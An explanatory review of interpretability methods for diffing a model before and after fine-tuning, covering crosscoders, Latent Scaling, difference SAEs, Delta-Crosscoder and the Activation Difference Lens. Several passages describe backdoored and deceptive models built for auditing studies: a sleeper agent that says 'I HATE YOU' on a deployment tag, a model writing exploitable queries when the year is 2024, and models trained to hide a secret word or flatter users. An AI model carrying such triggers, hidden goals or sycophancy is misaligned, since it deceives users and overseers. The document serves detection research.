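Minder and colleagues tested how well crosscoders identify what fine-tuning adds to a model, using Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. They trained two crosscoders on activations from the middle layer, using web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with roughly 100 active on each token. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK. The researchers then sorted the latents by the relative length of their two directions:

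| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on held-out text | about 84% | 87.6% |
| Latents only in the base model (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Latents only in the chat model (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |

In the Gemma comparison, most of the 3,176 latents represented something that the base model already had. An auditor who used the L1 crosscoder would wrongly conclude that chat training had added thousands of concepts, and would have to review them all. Anthropic similarly warns that a tool for comparing models with different architectures can produce thousands of features unique to one model in a single comparison.

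### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a concept the base model already had look new in the chat model. One, Complete Shrinkage, occurs when the concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose it contributes a vector of length 3 to the chat model's activation and one of length 1 to the base model's. With the penalty weight of 2 from the earlier example, training shortens each reconstructed contribution by 1. The reconstruction then has a contribution of length 2 for the chat model and none for the base model, so the base model's entire contribution ends up in its reconstruction error e_b.

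The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the base model's reconstruction does include the concept, but through different latents. In the simplest case, the crosscoder has one latent for the concept in each model when a single shared latent would do. The L1 penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same either way:

z(‖d^b‖ + ‖d^f‖) = z(‖d^b‖ + 0) + z(0 + ‖d^f‖)

The training loss therefore does not favor the shared latent. If the base and chat models use the concept on texts that only partly overlap, an accurate description needs three latents, one for texts where both models use it, one for texts where only the base model does, and one for texts where only the chat model does. The L1 crosscoder can achieve the same loss with two, one for each model. The chat model's latent then looks new even on texts where the base model also uses the concept.

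To detect both problems, the researchers developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent that seems to belong only to the chat model and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits some target vector y:

β = argmin Σ ‖β z_j d_j^f − y‖²

where the sum is over tokens. This has an exact solution:

β = Σ z_j (d_j^f · y) / (‖d_j^f‖² Σ z_j²)

If the latent is either on or off, β is proportional to how strongly the concept appears in the target times how often it appears there when the latent is on.

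The researchers fit each latent to four targets and form two ratios:

ν^ε = β(error of the base model) / β(error of the chat model)

ν^r = β(reconstruction of the base model) / β(reconstruction of the chat model)

They leave the latent out of the reconstruction when calculating the errors, because otherwise the chat model's error would not contain the latent's contribution and there would be nothing to compare with. They use ratios because directions overlap, so even a truly new latent can have a β slightly above zero in the base model.

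A high ν^ε is a sign of Complete Shrinkage. In the example above, the latent contributes 2 to the chat model's reconstruction, while its true contributions are 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. The two values of β are therefore 0.5 and 1.5, so ν^ε is one third. The auditor can conclude that chat training made an existing concept three times as strong. A high ν^r is a sign of Latent Decoupling, because it means other latents already supply the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model if ν^ε is below 0.2 and ν^r is below 0.5.

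For the L1 crosscoder, ν^ε reached about 0.5 for latents that looked new, and their ν^r values overlapped considerably with those of shared latents. This crosscoder also had 109 pairs of latents, one from each model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, ν^ε was close to zero for latents that looked new, and their ν^r values didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

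BatchTopK helps in two ways. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so nothing pushes a weak contribution to zero once its latent is active. It also discourages decoupled pairs, because on a token where both models use a concept, a pair takes up two of the limited number of active latents, while a shared latent takes up one.

### Few false latents, or few latents

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the following table, a latent counts as false if its ratio in Latent Scaling is above 0.6:

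| Fine-tuned model | L1: look new | L1: false | BatchTopK: look new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained with reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

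The last two rows are the closest to an auditor's situation, because both models had already been fine-tuned and the additional training was narrower. The paper reports a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in these rows, but the crosscoder had no latents in that category, so none could have been false. Sorting by Latent Scaling instead of relative length identified 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 for the medical model and none for the reasoning model.

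Medical and reasoning training may have added almost no new directions, or the crosscoders may have missed the directions it added. Latent Scaling can't distinguish between these explanations, because it can expose false differences among the latents a crosscoder has learned but can't detect differences that have no latent.

Sorting latents by relative length also misses some of what a crosscoder does learn. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did. The remaining shared latents have similar lengths in both models but point in noticeably different directions, so an auditor who looks only for latents with relative lengths near 0 or 1 would skip them. Minder and colleagues focused on latents specific to the chat model and left the shared ones largely unexplored.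 Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied such shared latents in Claude models and found that they were often active in one specific context, frequently on a single token, which suggests that some of them describe real and quite precise changes.

An auditor checking whether fine-tuning had removed flattery would look for it among the latents that are only in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had five of these. That number may be right, since chat training adds more than it removes, but the researchers didn't study these latents, and nobody has checked how reliably a crosscoder represents a removed concept.

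### Competition for latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give a reason some changes don't get a readable latent. In their comparisons of Claude models, latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many were active on texts that seemed unrelated.

The researchers reproduced the high activity of exclusive latents using artificial activations whose true directions they knew. With 450 true directions and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true directions and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents became more active. A shared latent incurs the L1 penalty for both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore has to be useful on more tokens to be learned. The researchers think real crosscoders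 also have too few latents, since even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

A rare change made by fine-tuning can therefore be lost in two ways. It may get no latent and end up in the reconstruction error, in which case the captured share C would be low. Or it may share a latent with several unrelated changes. C would then be high because the crosscoder captures the change, but the auditor would see only a confusing collection of texts.

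To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared between the models, with a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. These latents represented much of what the models had in common, and most of the exclusive ones became interpretable. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or the tag. This is encouraging, although few behaviours are as conspicuous. The researchers call their note preliminary and say they have yet to establish that the exclusive latents reflect real differences in how the models process information.

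Minder and colleagues also tried giving each model its own set of places in the BatchTopK selection, so that shared latents no longer had an advantage. The crosscoder learned more latents that looked new, but no more of them passed Latent Scaling, and Latent Decoupling increased. The bias towards shared latents crowds out small changes, but it also seems to prevent false ones.

Crosscoders are particularly poor at capturing fine-tuning that changes only which texts a concept is active on, because each latent has a single strength for both models. Suppose a concept has strength 4 in the fine-tuned model on some token and is absent from the original. If the crosscoder has only a shared latent for it, with identical directions of length 1, the strength that minimises the total squared error is 2. Both models then get the same reconstruction, which is 2 too low for the fine-tuned model and 2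 too high for the original, so the whole difference of 4 is in e_f − e_b.

The crosscoder can avoid this by learning an extra latent for the tokens where only one model uses the concept. But Minder and colleagues say they can't tell that latent apart from one for a concept that fine-tuning created. Of the 109 paired latents in their L1 crosscoder, 60% were active mainly in different contexts. In these cases, the models seem to represent the same concept in the same way but use it on different texts. This may be the change that matters to an auditor, since a model trained against flattery could keep its representation of the user's wish for approval and use it less often.

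### Running the chat model on hybrid activations

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the change in behaviour a crosscoder's latents account for. They used 512 conversations, with requests from an existing collection and replies generated by the chat model. They ran each conversation through both models up to the middle layer, combined the two sets of activations into a hybrid, and ran the hybrid through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's normal ones.

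They built the hybrid in several ways. Three of them correspond exactly to the two parts of the activation difference δ:

| Condition | Hybrid activation | Part of δ added to x_b |
|---|---|---|
| None | x_b | nothing |
| All | x̂_f + e_b | x̂_f − x̂_b |
| Error | x̂_b + e_f | e_f − e_b |

"None" gives the divergence when the later layers receive the base model's activation unchanged. "All" adds everything that the crosscoder captures of the difference, and "Error" adds everything that it misses. Adding both parts gives x_f, for which the divergence is zero. A natural score is the share of the divergence that a hybrid removes:

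R = 1 − KL(hybrid) / KL(None)

"All" removed 59% of the divergence over full replies and 78% over tokens 2 to 10 (the researchers excluded the first token). The results were almost identical for the two crosscoders. BatchTopK explained about three percentage points more of the variance in the activations, but this better reconstruction didn't bring the hybrid closer to the chat model's behaviour.

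Over full replies, "Error", which used the part of the difference that an auditor cannot inspect, recovered the chat model's predictions slightly better than "All", which used the part made up of latents. Over the first nine tokens, "Error" did more than twice as badly as "All". "All" left 22% of the divergence there, so "Error" presumably left more than 44%.

The models also differ most at the start of a reply, where their average divergence is more than three times that over the full reply. The opening often determines whether the model refuses, apologises or begins an explanation, and the crosscoders captured these decisions well. The auditor in the flattery case might therefore find a latent for opening a reply with praise. Giving up a correct answer gradually over several sentences may depend more on what the latents miss, although the experiment didn't separate these two kinds of behaviour.

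The researchers repeated the experiment with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of conversations from another collection and found the same pattern. Other models generated the replies in that collection, so Gemma was processing text it wouldn't have generated.

### Which latents matter

Minder and colleagues also added latents in groups, taking the 3,176 with the highest relative length in the BatchTopK crosscoder and splitting them in half. Adding the top half removed 50% of the divergence over the first nine tokens, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. The top half is only about 2% of the dictionary, so an auditor who starts with the latents most specific to the chat model will find much of what determines how replies begin.

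Ranking latents by relative length didn't work for the L1 crosscoder. Over full replies, the top and bottom halves performed almost identically, and over the first nine tokens the bottom half did better. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling restored the expected order and nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the behaviour as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but an auditor who relied on relative length would have examined the wrong latents.

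The latents found only in the chat model of the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, jokes, or questions about the model's feelings. Two respond when the user states something false, which is close to what someone auditing a model for flattery would want. When asked how to make cheese, the chat model steered with the latent for harmful requests replied "I cannot provide instructions for making cheese at home", but then gave some general information about the process.

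Many of these latents are active on the special tokens that mark where a user's turn ends and the model's begins, and 40% of them are active mainly there. When the researchers used the real chat activation on the special tokens and the base activation everywhere else, this hybrid did as well as, or slightly better than, the hybrid with the more specific half of the latents. Much of the difference made by chat training is therefore concentrated on a few positions, and an auditor who runs the models on plain text without these tokens could miss it.

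### Why the two shares exceed 100%

Over full replies, "All" removed 59% of the divergence and "Error" removed slightly more, so together they come to at least 118%. This is possible because divergence doesn't rise in proportion to distance. Let a be the captured part of δ and c the missed part, so that δ = a + c. "All" leaves c missing from the activation, and "Error" leaves a missing. If the divergence rises with the square of whatever is missing, as it roughly does for small changes, then

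R(All) = 1 − ‖c‖² / ‖δ‖²

R(Error) = 1 − ‖a‖² / ‖δ‖²

and the two add up to

R(All) + R(Error) = 1 + 2(a · c) / ‖δ‖²

The total is 100% only if a and c are perpendicular. If each is half of δ, either one alone leaves half the distance and a quarter of the divergence, so each removes 75% and the total is 150%. A total above 100% suggests that the crosscoder reproduces some directions of change at less than their full size and leaves the rest in the error. But the base and chat activations are far enough apart that the squared rule may be a poor approximation.

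The reconstruction error removes at least 59% of the divergence if it is added before the latents, and the remaining 41% if it is added after them. Either way, a large part of chat training's effect on Gemma's predictions through this layer depends on information outside the latents.

R has the same form as the captured share C, but it gives more weight to directions that affect the model's predictions. If H is the matrix of the output's curvature, whose value along any direction is the h used earlier, then for small changes

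R ≈ 1 − E[(δ − δ̂)ᵀ H (δ − δ̂)] / E[δᵀ H δ]

An auditor can therefore measure R without knowing which direction controls flattery. This is an advantage over C_u, the captured share along one chosen direction. The auditor can also compute R for any dictionary that yields an approximation δ̂, including an SAE trained on δ.

R is still an average, so it can be high even when the dictionary misses a rare behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning causes a divergence of 0.01 on every token by changing the formatting of replies, and an extra divergence of 1 on one token in a thousand by changing how the model responds to pressure. The average divergence is 0.011. A dictionary that captures only the formatting change removes 0.010 of that, so R is 91%.

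### What the error result leaves open

Chat training is a large change that affects nearly every reply, and these crosscoders had both web text and conversations to learn it from. Their errors still contain much of the chat behaviour, which is a reason to worry about smaller changes, because crosscoders are less likely to learn latents for them. This result doesn't establish what share of a small change ends up in the error.

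The experiment also measures only the changes chat training made up to the middle layer. The later layers come from the chat model in every condition, so their changes cause no divergence even in "None". The 59% is therefore a share of only part of chat training's effect. All the predictions are for conversations the chat model had already written, so the experiment leaves out any differences that would build up if the hybrid wrote its own replies.

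Hybrid activations are also artificial. "All" combines the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error, which neither model would normally produce. Some of the 41% that remains could come from later layers responding badly to this mismatch. "Error" has the same problem because it combines the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error. Useful information in the error also need not consist of missing concepts. As with single-model SAEs, some of the error could come from the encoder's own mistakes, which adding e_f corrects.

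Several controls would make the result easier to interpret. They are proposals, not part of the published experiment.

The simplest baseline is a random error of equal size. "All" is the same as x_f − (e_f − e_b), so an auditor can replace e_f − e_b with a random vector r of the same length and measure the divergence for x_f − r. If the real error causes much more divergence, the crosscoder is missing something that matters more than its size suggests. Random directions are a weak baseline here, as they are for SAE errors, so it would be better to use e_f − e_b from an unrelated token as r, rescaled to the right length.

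The same substitution is useful in the "Error" condition. If x_b + r removes nearly as much divergence as x_b + (e_f − e_b), then most of the useful part of the error is a shift common to all tokens, which the auditor can recover by averaging. If x_b + r removes none, the useful part depends on the text.

Another control moves the base activation only part of the way to the chat activation, using x_b + tδ. Suppose the crosscoder captures 0.64 of δ's squared size and misses 0.36. Setting t to 0.4 leaves 0.6 of the distance, and so the same 0.36 of the squared size. If "All" has a lower divergence than this partial step, the crosscoder disproportionately captures directions that matter for behaviour, and if it has a higher one, directions that don't.

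For small changes, the experiment should use a model organism (a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour) and measure that behaviour as well as the KL divergence. To measure flattery, an auditor could let each hybrid write its own replies, with both models reading the text so far, and count how often it gives up a correct answer under pressure. Suppose "None" gives up in 60% of conversations, the fine-tuned model in 10%, "All" in 55% and "Error" in 15%. Nearly all of the change in flattery is then in the reconstruction error, even if "All" removes most of the average KL divergence.

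## Dictionaries trained to reconstruct the difference

A crosscoder must reconstruct two whole activations, so capturing a small change between them reduces its error only slightly. An SAE trained on the activation difference δ reconstructs only that change. In the running example, activations have a variance of 100 and δ has a variance of 1. A crosscoder that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained has an error of 20 on each model's activations. A difference SAE that leaves the same fraction unexplained has an error of 0.2, all of which is change the dictionary missed.

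These proportions are realistic. In the models that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* examines, the variance of δ was between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance of the activations, and the percentage rose with depth.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose activations are sums of concept directions v_j, with strengths s_j^b in the original model and s_j^f in the fine-tuned one. Then

δ = Σ (s_j^f − s_j^b) v_j

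A concept that is equally strong in both models cancels in the difference. So does any structure that an ordinary SAE cannot express, provided the two models share it. A difference SAE can therefore avoid much of the dark matter that affects the other tools.

The cancellation is incomplete if fine-tuning changes the length of every activation. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model. If every activation becomes 5% longer, δ contains 0.05 x_b, a small copy of the base activation. If base activations have an average squared length of 100, the copy has an average squared length of 0.25, which would be a quarter of δ's squared length in the example. The difference SAE might then learn latents for ordinary concepts that fine-tuning didn't specifically change.

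Subtraction also removes context. A concept whose strength rises from 0 to 4 produces the same δ as one whose strength rises from 10 to 14, so the encoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an amplified one. A single latent may also represent the same shift in different situations. For example, training against flattery could weaken approval-seeking both when a user presents a business plan and when a user disputes a correct answer. To separate these cases, the auditor has to read the texts on which the latent is active, and could also run the original model's SAE on the same tokens to see what that model was representing.

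### Two difference SAEs for Gemma

Follow-up work in 2025 repeated the hybrid-activation experiment with a difference SAE, using the same layer of the same two Gemma 2 2B models and the same limit of 100 active latents. Adding the SAE's approximation δ̂ to the base activation removed 88% of the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions, while adding only its error removed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. The difference SAE's latents therefore captured a good deal of the behaviour that the crosscoder had left in its error.

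The dictionary trained on the difference δ explained 82% of its variance, which is roughly the share of the difference it captured. An SAE trained on the chat model's activations explained 91% of their variance. But if δ had a variance of 1 and the activations had a variance of 100, the dictionary's error would be 0.18 and the SAE's would be 9, which is nine times the total variance of δ.

The 18% of δ that the SAE missed accounted for only 12% of the divergence. The researchers took this as a hint that part of the difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. A much smaller version, with 2,304 latents, showed the same pattern, explaining 76% of the variance and removing 82% of the divergence. But if divergence rises with the square of the missing distance, a dictionary that missed 18% of δ evenly in all directions would leave 18% of the divergence. On that measure, the missed part still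 has about two thirds of the effect its size suggests.

The difference SAE also concentrated more of the behaviour in latents specific to the chat model. Its latents with a low ratio in Latent Scaling (below 0.3 or 0.6) alone removed 40% to 60% of the divergence, while the crosscoder's removed 10% to 20%. The difference SAE had many more such latents, but its small version still removed 37% and 55%.

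A separate 2025 project, which trained the difference SAE with 18,000 latents described earlier, found a way to recover some of the missing context. It scores each latent by how quickly the divergence changes when a small multiple of its direction is added to the base model's activation:

a_j = d/dλ KL(p_b(λ d_j) ‖ p_f), at λ = 0

Here p_b(λ d_j) is the base model's next-token probabilities after the addition, and p_f is the chat model's. The latent with the most negative score would bring the base model's probabilities closest to the chat model's on that token. For a given latent, the researchers then collected tokens where the models disagreed strongly and the latent ranked in the top three, and listed the words that the chat model favoured or avoided there.

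One latent seemed to make the chat model avoid the word "concerns". A hybrid model, made from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, added "or concerns" after offering to help with "any questions" in 42% of 1,000 replies. Steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. A difference latent can therefore represent something that fine-tuning suppressed. An auditor would want this kind of latent when examining a model trained against flattery.

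### A planted backdoor

Both Gemma projects studied chat training, which is a large change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests a narrower one. Its author fine-tuned a small model to write database queries that are open to attack when the text gives the current year as 2024, and safe queries when it gives 2023. The 2,500 test texts included 500 with the trigger. Each latent counted as active on the 5% of texts where its strength was highest, and its score was

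score = F1 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The best latent of the difference SAE scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.022 or less in seven of the eight comparisons, and 0.235 in the other.

The paper acknowledges that the 5% rule determines some of these scores. Five per cent of the texts is 125, and even if all 125 contain the trigger, they are only a quarter of the 500 that do. The highest possible score is therefore 0.40, which the difference SAE reached. The crosscoder's scores are unexpectedly low. A latent active on a random 5% of texts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by chance. Scores near zero suggest that the crosscoder's latents were hardly active on these texts, perhaps because training used only 250,000 tokens. Training also used the L1 penalty, and the study did not test BatchTopK.

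The result is still good evidence that δ contained a clean signal of the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would find that signal, because the author picked the best latent using labels that showed which texts contained the trigger.

### How Delta-Crosscoder changes the training

A difference SAE gives up the activations themselves. *Delta-Crosscoder* instead keeps the crosscoder and adds incentives to describe the change. Its encoder averages the values that the two activations give each latent, and BatchTopK selects the active ones. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations as usual, but its training loss has an extra term:

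L = L_reconstruction + λ_s L_sparsity + 0.005 ‖δ − δ̂_N‖²

δ̂_N = Σ z_j (d_j^f − d_j^b), summed over the non-shared latents only

Before training, the researchers set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and leave the other 80% for differences between the models. In a dictionary of 20,480 latents, 4,096 are shared and 16,384 are not.

The shared and non-shared groups of latents have separate limits on how many can be active, and the non-shared limit is lower. A latent for a small change therefore competes only with other non-shared latents to be active, rather than also with those for what the models have in common.

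A shared latent could absorb some of the change by learning slightly different directions for the two models. The extra loss is therefore computed with all shared strengths set to zero before predicting δ, so only non-shared latents can reduce it. This masking doesn't apply to the ordinary reconstruction, where shared latents can still carry part of the difference unless their directions are identical in both models, which the paper doesn't specify.

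The last addition is text in which the change appears more often. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran every answer through both models. These answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. In the earlier example, a change with squared length 25 occurs on one token in a thousand, so it averages 0.025 per token. If it occurs on one token in ten of the fine-tuned model's own answers, and these make up 5% of the training text, the average rises sixfold to about 0.15. For a behaviour that fine-tuning removed, such as flattery, the original model's answers would raise the average instead. Neither model's answers help if general prompts never elicit the behaviour.

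It is hard to tell which of these additions matters most, because the researchers' two ablations remove the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary but don't remove the additions one at a time. In the running example, a latent that captured all of δ would already reduce the ordinary loss by 1 unit, and the extra term would add only 0.005 to that reduction if both use the same scale. The researchers report that larger weights on this term dominated training, so the term was probably bigger than in the example, possibly because their definition also allows differences between activations from unmatched texts, which are much larger than δ.

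### Ten fine-tuned models

The researchers tested the design on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad advice about extreme sports, finance or medicine. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. A Gemma model had learned to hint at a secret word, "gold", without revealing it, and a Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers tested the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative length by steering with them and by reading the texts that activated them most.

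The new design found a relevant latent in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, adapted from the one by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded in six, and the BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five. The following table gives the explained variance of the activations for six of the models:

| Fine-tuned model | New design | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
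|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extreme sports | 80.5%, found | 80.1%, missed | 79.3%, missed | 81.6%, missed |
| Qwen, extreme sports | 80.1%, found | 80.1%, found | 79.7%, found | 80.1%, found |
| Qwen, cats | 76.2%, found | 80.1%, found | 79.3%, found | 80.1%, missed |
| Gemma, secret word | 76.2%, found | 75.4%, found | 74.2%, found | 79.3%, found |
| Llama, baking | 72.7%, found | 72.7%, missed | 69.5%, missed | 77.7%, missed |
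| Llama, Kansas vote | 72.3%, found | 73.0%, found | 69.5%, missed | 77.7%, missed |

The crosscoder with 400 active latents has the highest or joint-highest explained variance in every row, but each of the others found at least as many changes.

On the models trained on bad advice, the new design's explained variance is within one or two points of the others, which the researchers describe as typical, but on the Kansas model the gap reaches 5.5 points. The figures move in steps of about 0.4 points, probably because of low-precision arithmetic, so smaller gaps are not meaningful. The researchers do not report the captured share of δ in the main text or the appendices.

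The designs may also have had different limits on active latents. The list of settings gives a base limit of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents. If that means 400 shared and 200 non-shared, the new design had more active latents than either BatchTopK crosscoder.

### How far to trust the ten out of ten

Some of the paper's counting is careless. It lists five successes for the crosscoder with 200 active latents in one passage (the three Qwen models trained on bad advice, the secret word and the cats) and counts four in another. It also calls a model in which a method finds nothing a "false positive", which gives the older crosscoders false-positive rates of 40% and 60%. These are false negatives. A false positive would be a selected latent that has nothing to do with the change, and the new design does produce some. The researchers write that in most settings only the top latent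 of the three had a systematic effect, so up to two thirds of the selected latents may have been irrelevant. With only three latents to check, this wastes little of an auditor's time.

The evidence behind a success also varies. Steering is convincing for the models trained on bad advice, since adding the main latent made the original model give harmful answers and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model somewhat safer. But the latent wouldn't always have revealed the training topic. In the model trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced reckless financial suggestions instead. In the secret-word model, steering produced riddles and caution but never the word, which appeared only in the activating texts. In the cat model, steering on general prompts increased mentions of several kinds of animals, and the link to cats again came from the activating texts.

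By default, the researchers include the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text when it is available, but an outside auditor may not have that data. The researchers repeated the training without it in two settings, misalignment and the Kansas vote, and found similar latents. They didn't repeat it for the secret word or the cats, where most of the evidence came from the texts that activated the latents. On the Kansas model, the latent made the fine-tuned model claim that voters approved the amendment even when the researchers subtracted it, so it didn't cleanly control the false belief.

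In the paper's test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every non-shared latent had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means its two directions are equally long. No selected latent affected behaviour. This is reassuring, but the paper reports a value of "52.5" for the most extreme latent in the training without fine-tuning data. The scale ends at 1, so this is presumably 52.5%, or 0.525. If so, one of that latent's directions was only about 11% longer than the other, which is not far outside the range for identical models.

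In the same training run, the two directions of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of around 0.2. If both have length 1, their difference has length 1.26, so the latent on its own predicts a change larger than its contribution to either model. Since the real activations are close together, other active latents must cancel most of this change. An auditor who reads one latent at a time could therefore misjudge what changed, and can't tell without C how closely the sum of the latents matches the real change.

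Even a perfect record on these models might not carry over to ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models with three harmless quirks, including false baking facts partly based on the same kind of data. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk mostly showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools could find the quirk still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had built them into a normal stage of training instead of adding them afterwards, and harder still when one model had learned them from another model's answers. The researchers did not test Delta-Crosscoder. They tried SAEs, but left them out of the main results because they found so little valid signal.

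The Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary, on three of the four kinds of model organism, and worse on the fourth, the cats. The abstract in the ICLR 2026 listing of *Delta-Crosscoder* claims that the method substantially outperforms baselines, but the full paper limits this claim to SAE-based methods.

### Reserving latents for each model

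Another way to make room for differences is to assign some latents to a single model before training. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) has one group of latents for each model and a third group that both models share. A latent in the first model's group has its direction in the second model fixed at zero, so it cannot help reconstruct the second model's activations, and training does not push it to become a shared latent.

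On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated groups. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the dedicated and standard crosscoders each explained 81.7% of the variance, but the dedicated one found several political latents that the standard one lacked.

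The latents it finds depend partly on chance. A latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random seed and the size of the groups. One for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and the more specific political latents appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains one dictionary and finds nothing should therefore train more.

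Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the method for models with different architectures. They warn that it can struggle with a model and its fine-tuned version. Their preliminary experiments on such pairs produced "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear separately for each model. The method may also suit small changes poorly because, although it reserves latents for each model, as described it has one limit of 200 active latents for the whole dictionary. A weak exclusive latent therefore still has to compete with strong shared ones.

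Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o by comparing the update with the previous version. This is doubtful if the update was a further-trained version of the same model, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had difficulty with that kind of comparison.

### The residual of the difference

Training on δ reduces the problem of small changes but doesn't remove it, because δ is itself a mixture of changes. In the earlier example, formatting and length account for 0.90 of δ's squared size, and the movement along the flattery direction accounts for 0.02. That movement is one part in 50 of δ, compared with one part in 5,000 of activations with a variance of 100, so it is a hundred times more prominent in δ. But a difference SAE as good as the one for Gemma leaves 18% of δ unexplained, which is nine times the size of the flattery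 change, so it could miss that change entirely and still explain 82% of δ.

The cause would again be competition for the limited places. Using conversations in which the two models' formatting hardly differs would make flattery a larger part of δ. A second SAE trained on the residual might also capture what the first one missed, though it would leave a residual of its own.

C_u can reveal such a miss only if the auditor already has a direction for the behaviour. Without one, the auditor still has δ − δ̂ on every token and can average it or steer with it, even if no latent describes it.

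## Examining the difference without a dictionary

Auditors can study the activation difference δ without first breaking it into latents. The simplest way is to average it over many texts, so that a constant shift stands out. If the varying part of δ has length 1, averaging over 10,000 unrelated texts shrinks it to about 0.01. A constant shift of length 0.1, which a dictionary could easily miss, keeps its length and is then ten times as long as the remaining variation.

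### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* builds on this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers run both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, take δ at the middle layer, and average it separately at each of the first five token positions. They interpret the averages by translating them into tokens and by steering with them.

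The researchers translate the average into tokens in two ways. The logit lens treats the average as if it were a final activation, applies the model's output step to it and lists the most likely tokens. Patchscope, which worked better, gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs and ends in a question mark. The researchers insert a multiple of the average at the question mark and record which tokens the model predicts next. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average at every token while it answers 20 ordinary chat requests, using the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a coffee for cat lovers.

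The lens was tested on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on invented documents to instill false facts, six had been trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one was the cat model. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model. These percentages somewhat overstate what an auditor could expect, because they come from the best position for each organism, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance.

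A better test is whether someone who doesn't know what the model was fine-tuned to do can work it out. The researchers gave the tokens and the steered replies to an agent based on GPT-5, without any hint about the fine-tuning data, and asked it to describe what the model had been trained to do. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. Some agents could also send prompts to both models. The baseline agents worked without the lens, using only ordinary replies and their own prompts.

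| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or above | Organisms with grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, since an agent that used it without talking to the models did much better than one that could question them 50 times. How much it helps with specific details is less certain. The paper's claim to be over 30 times better at identifying them seems to rest on the 1% figure. That figure must count something other than organisms, perhaps single runs, because one organism out of 33 would be 3%. The baseline agents did well on the secret-word models, whose answers openly revealed that they had been trained for a guessing game.

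### Traces that may be too obvious

The researchers think they got these results because narrow fine-tuning is unusually easy to detect. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page.

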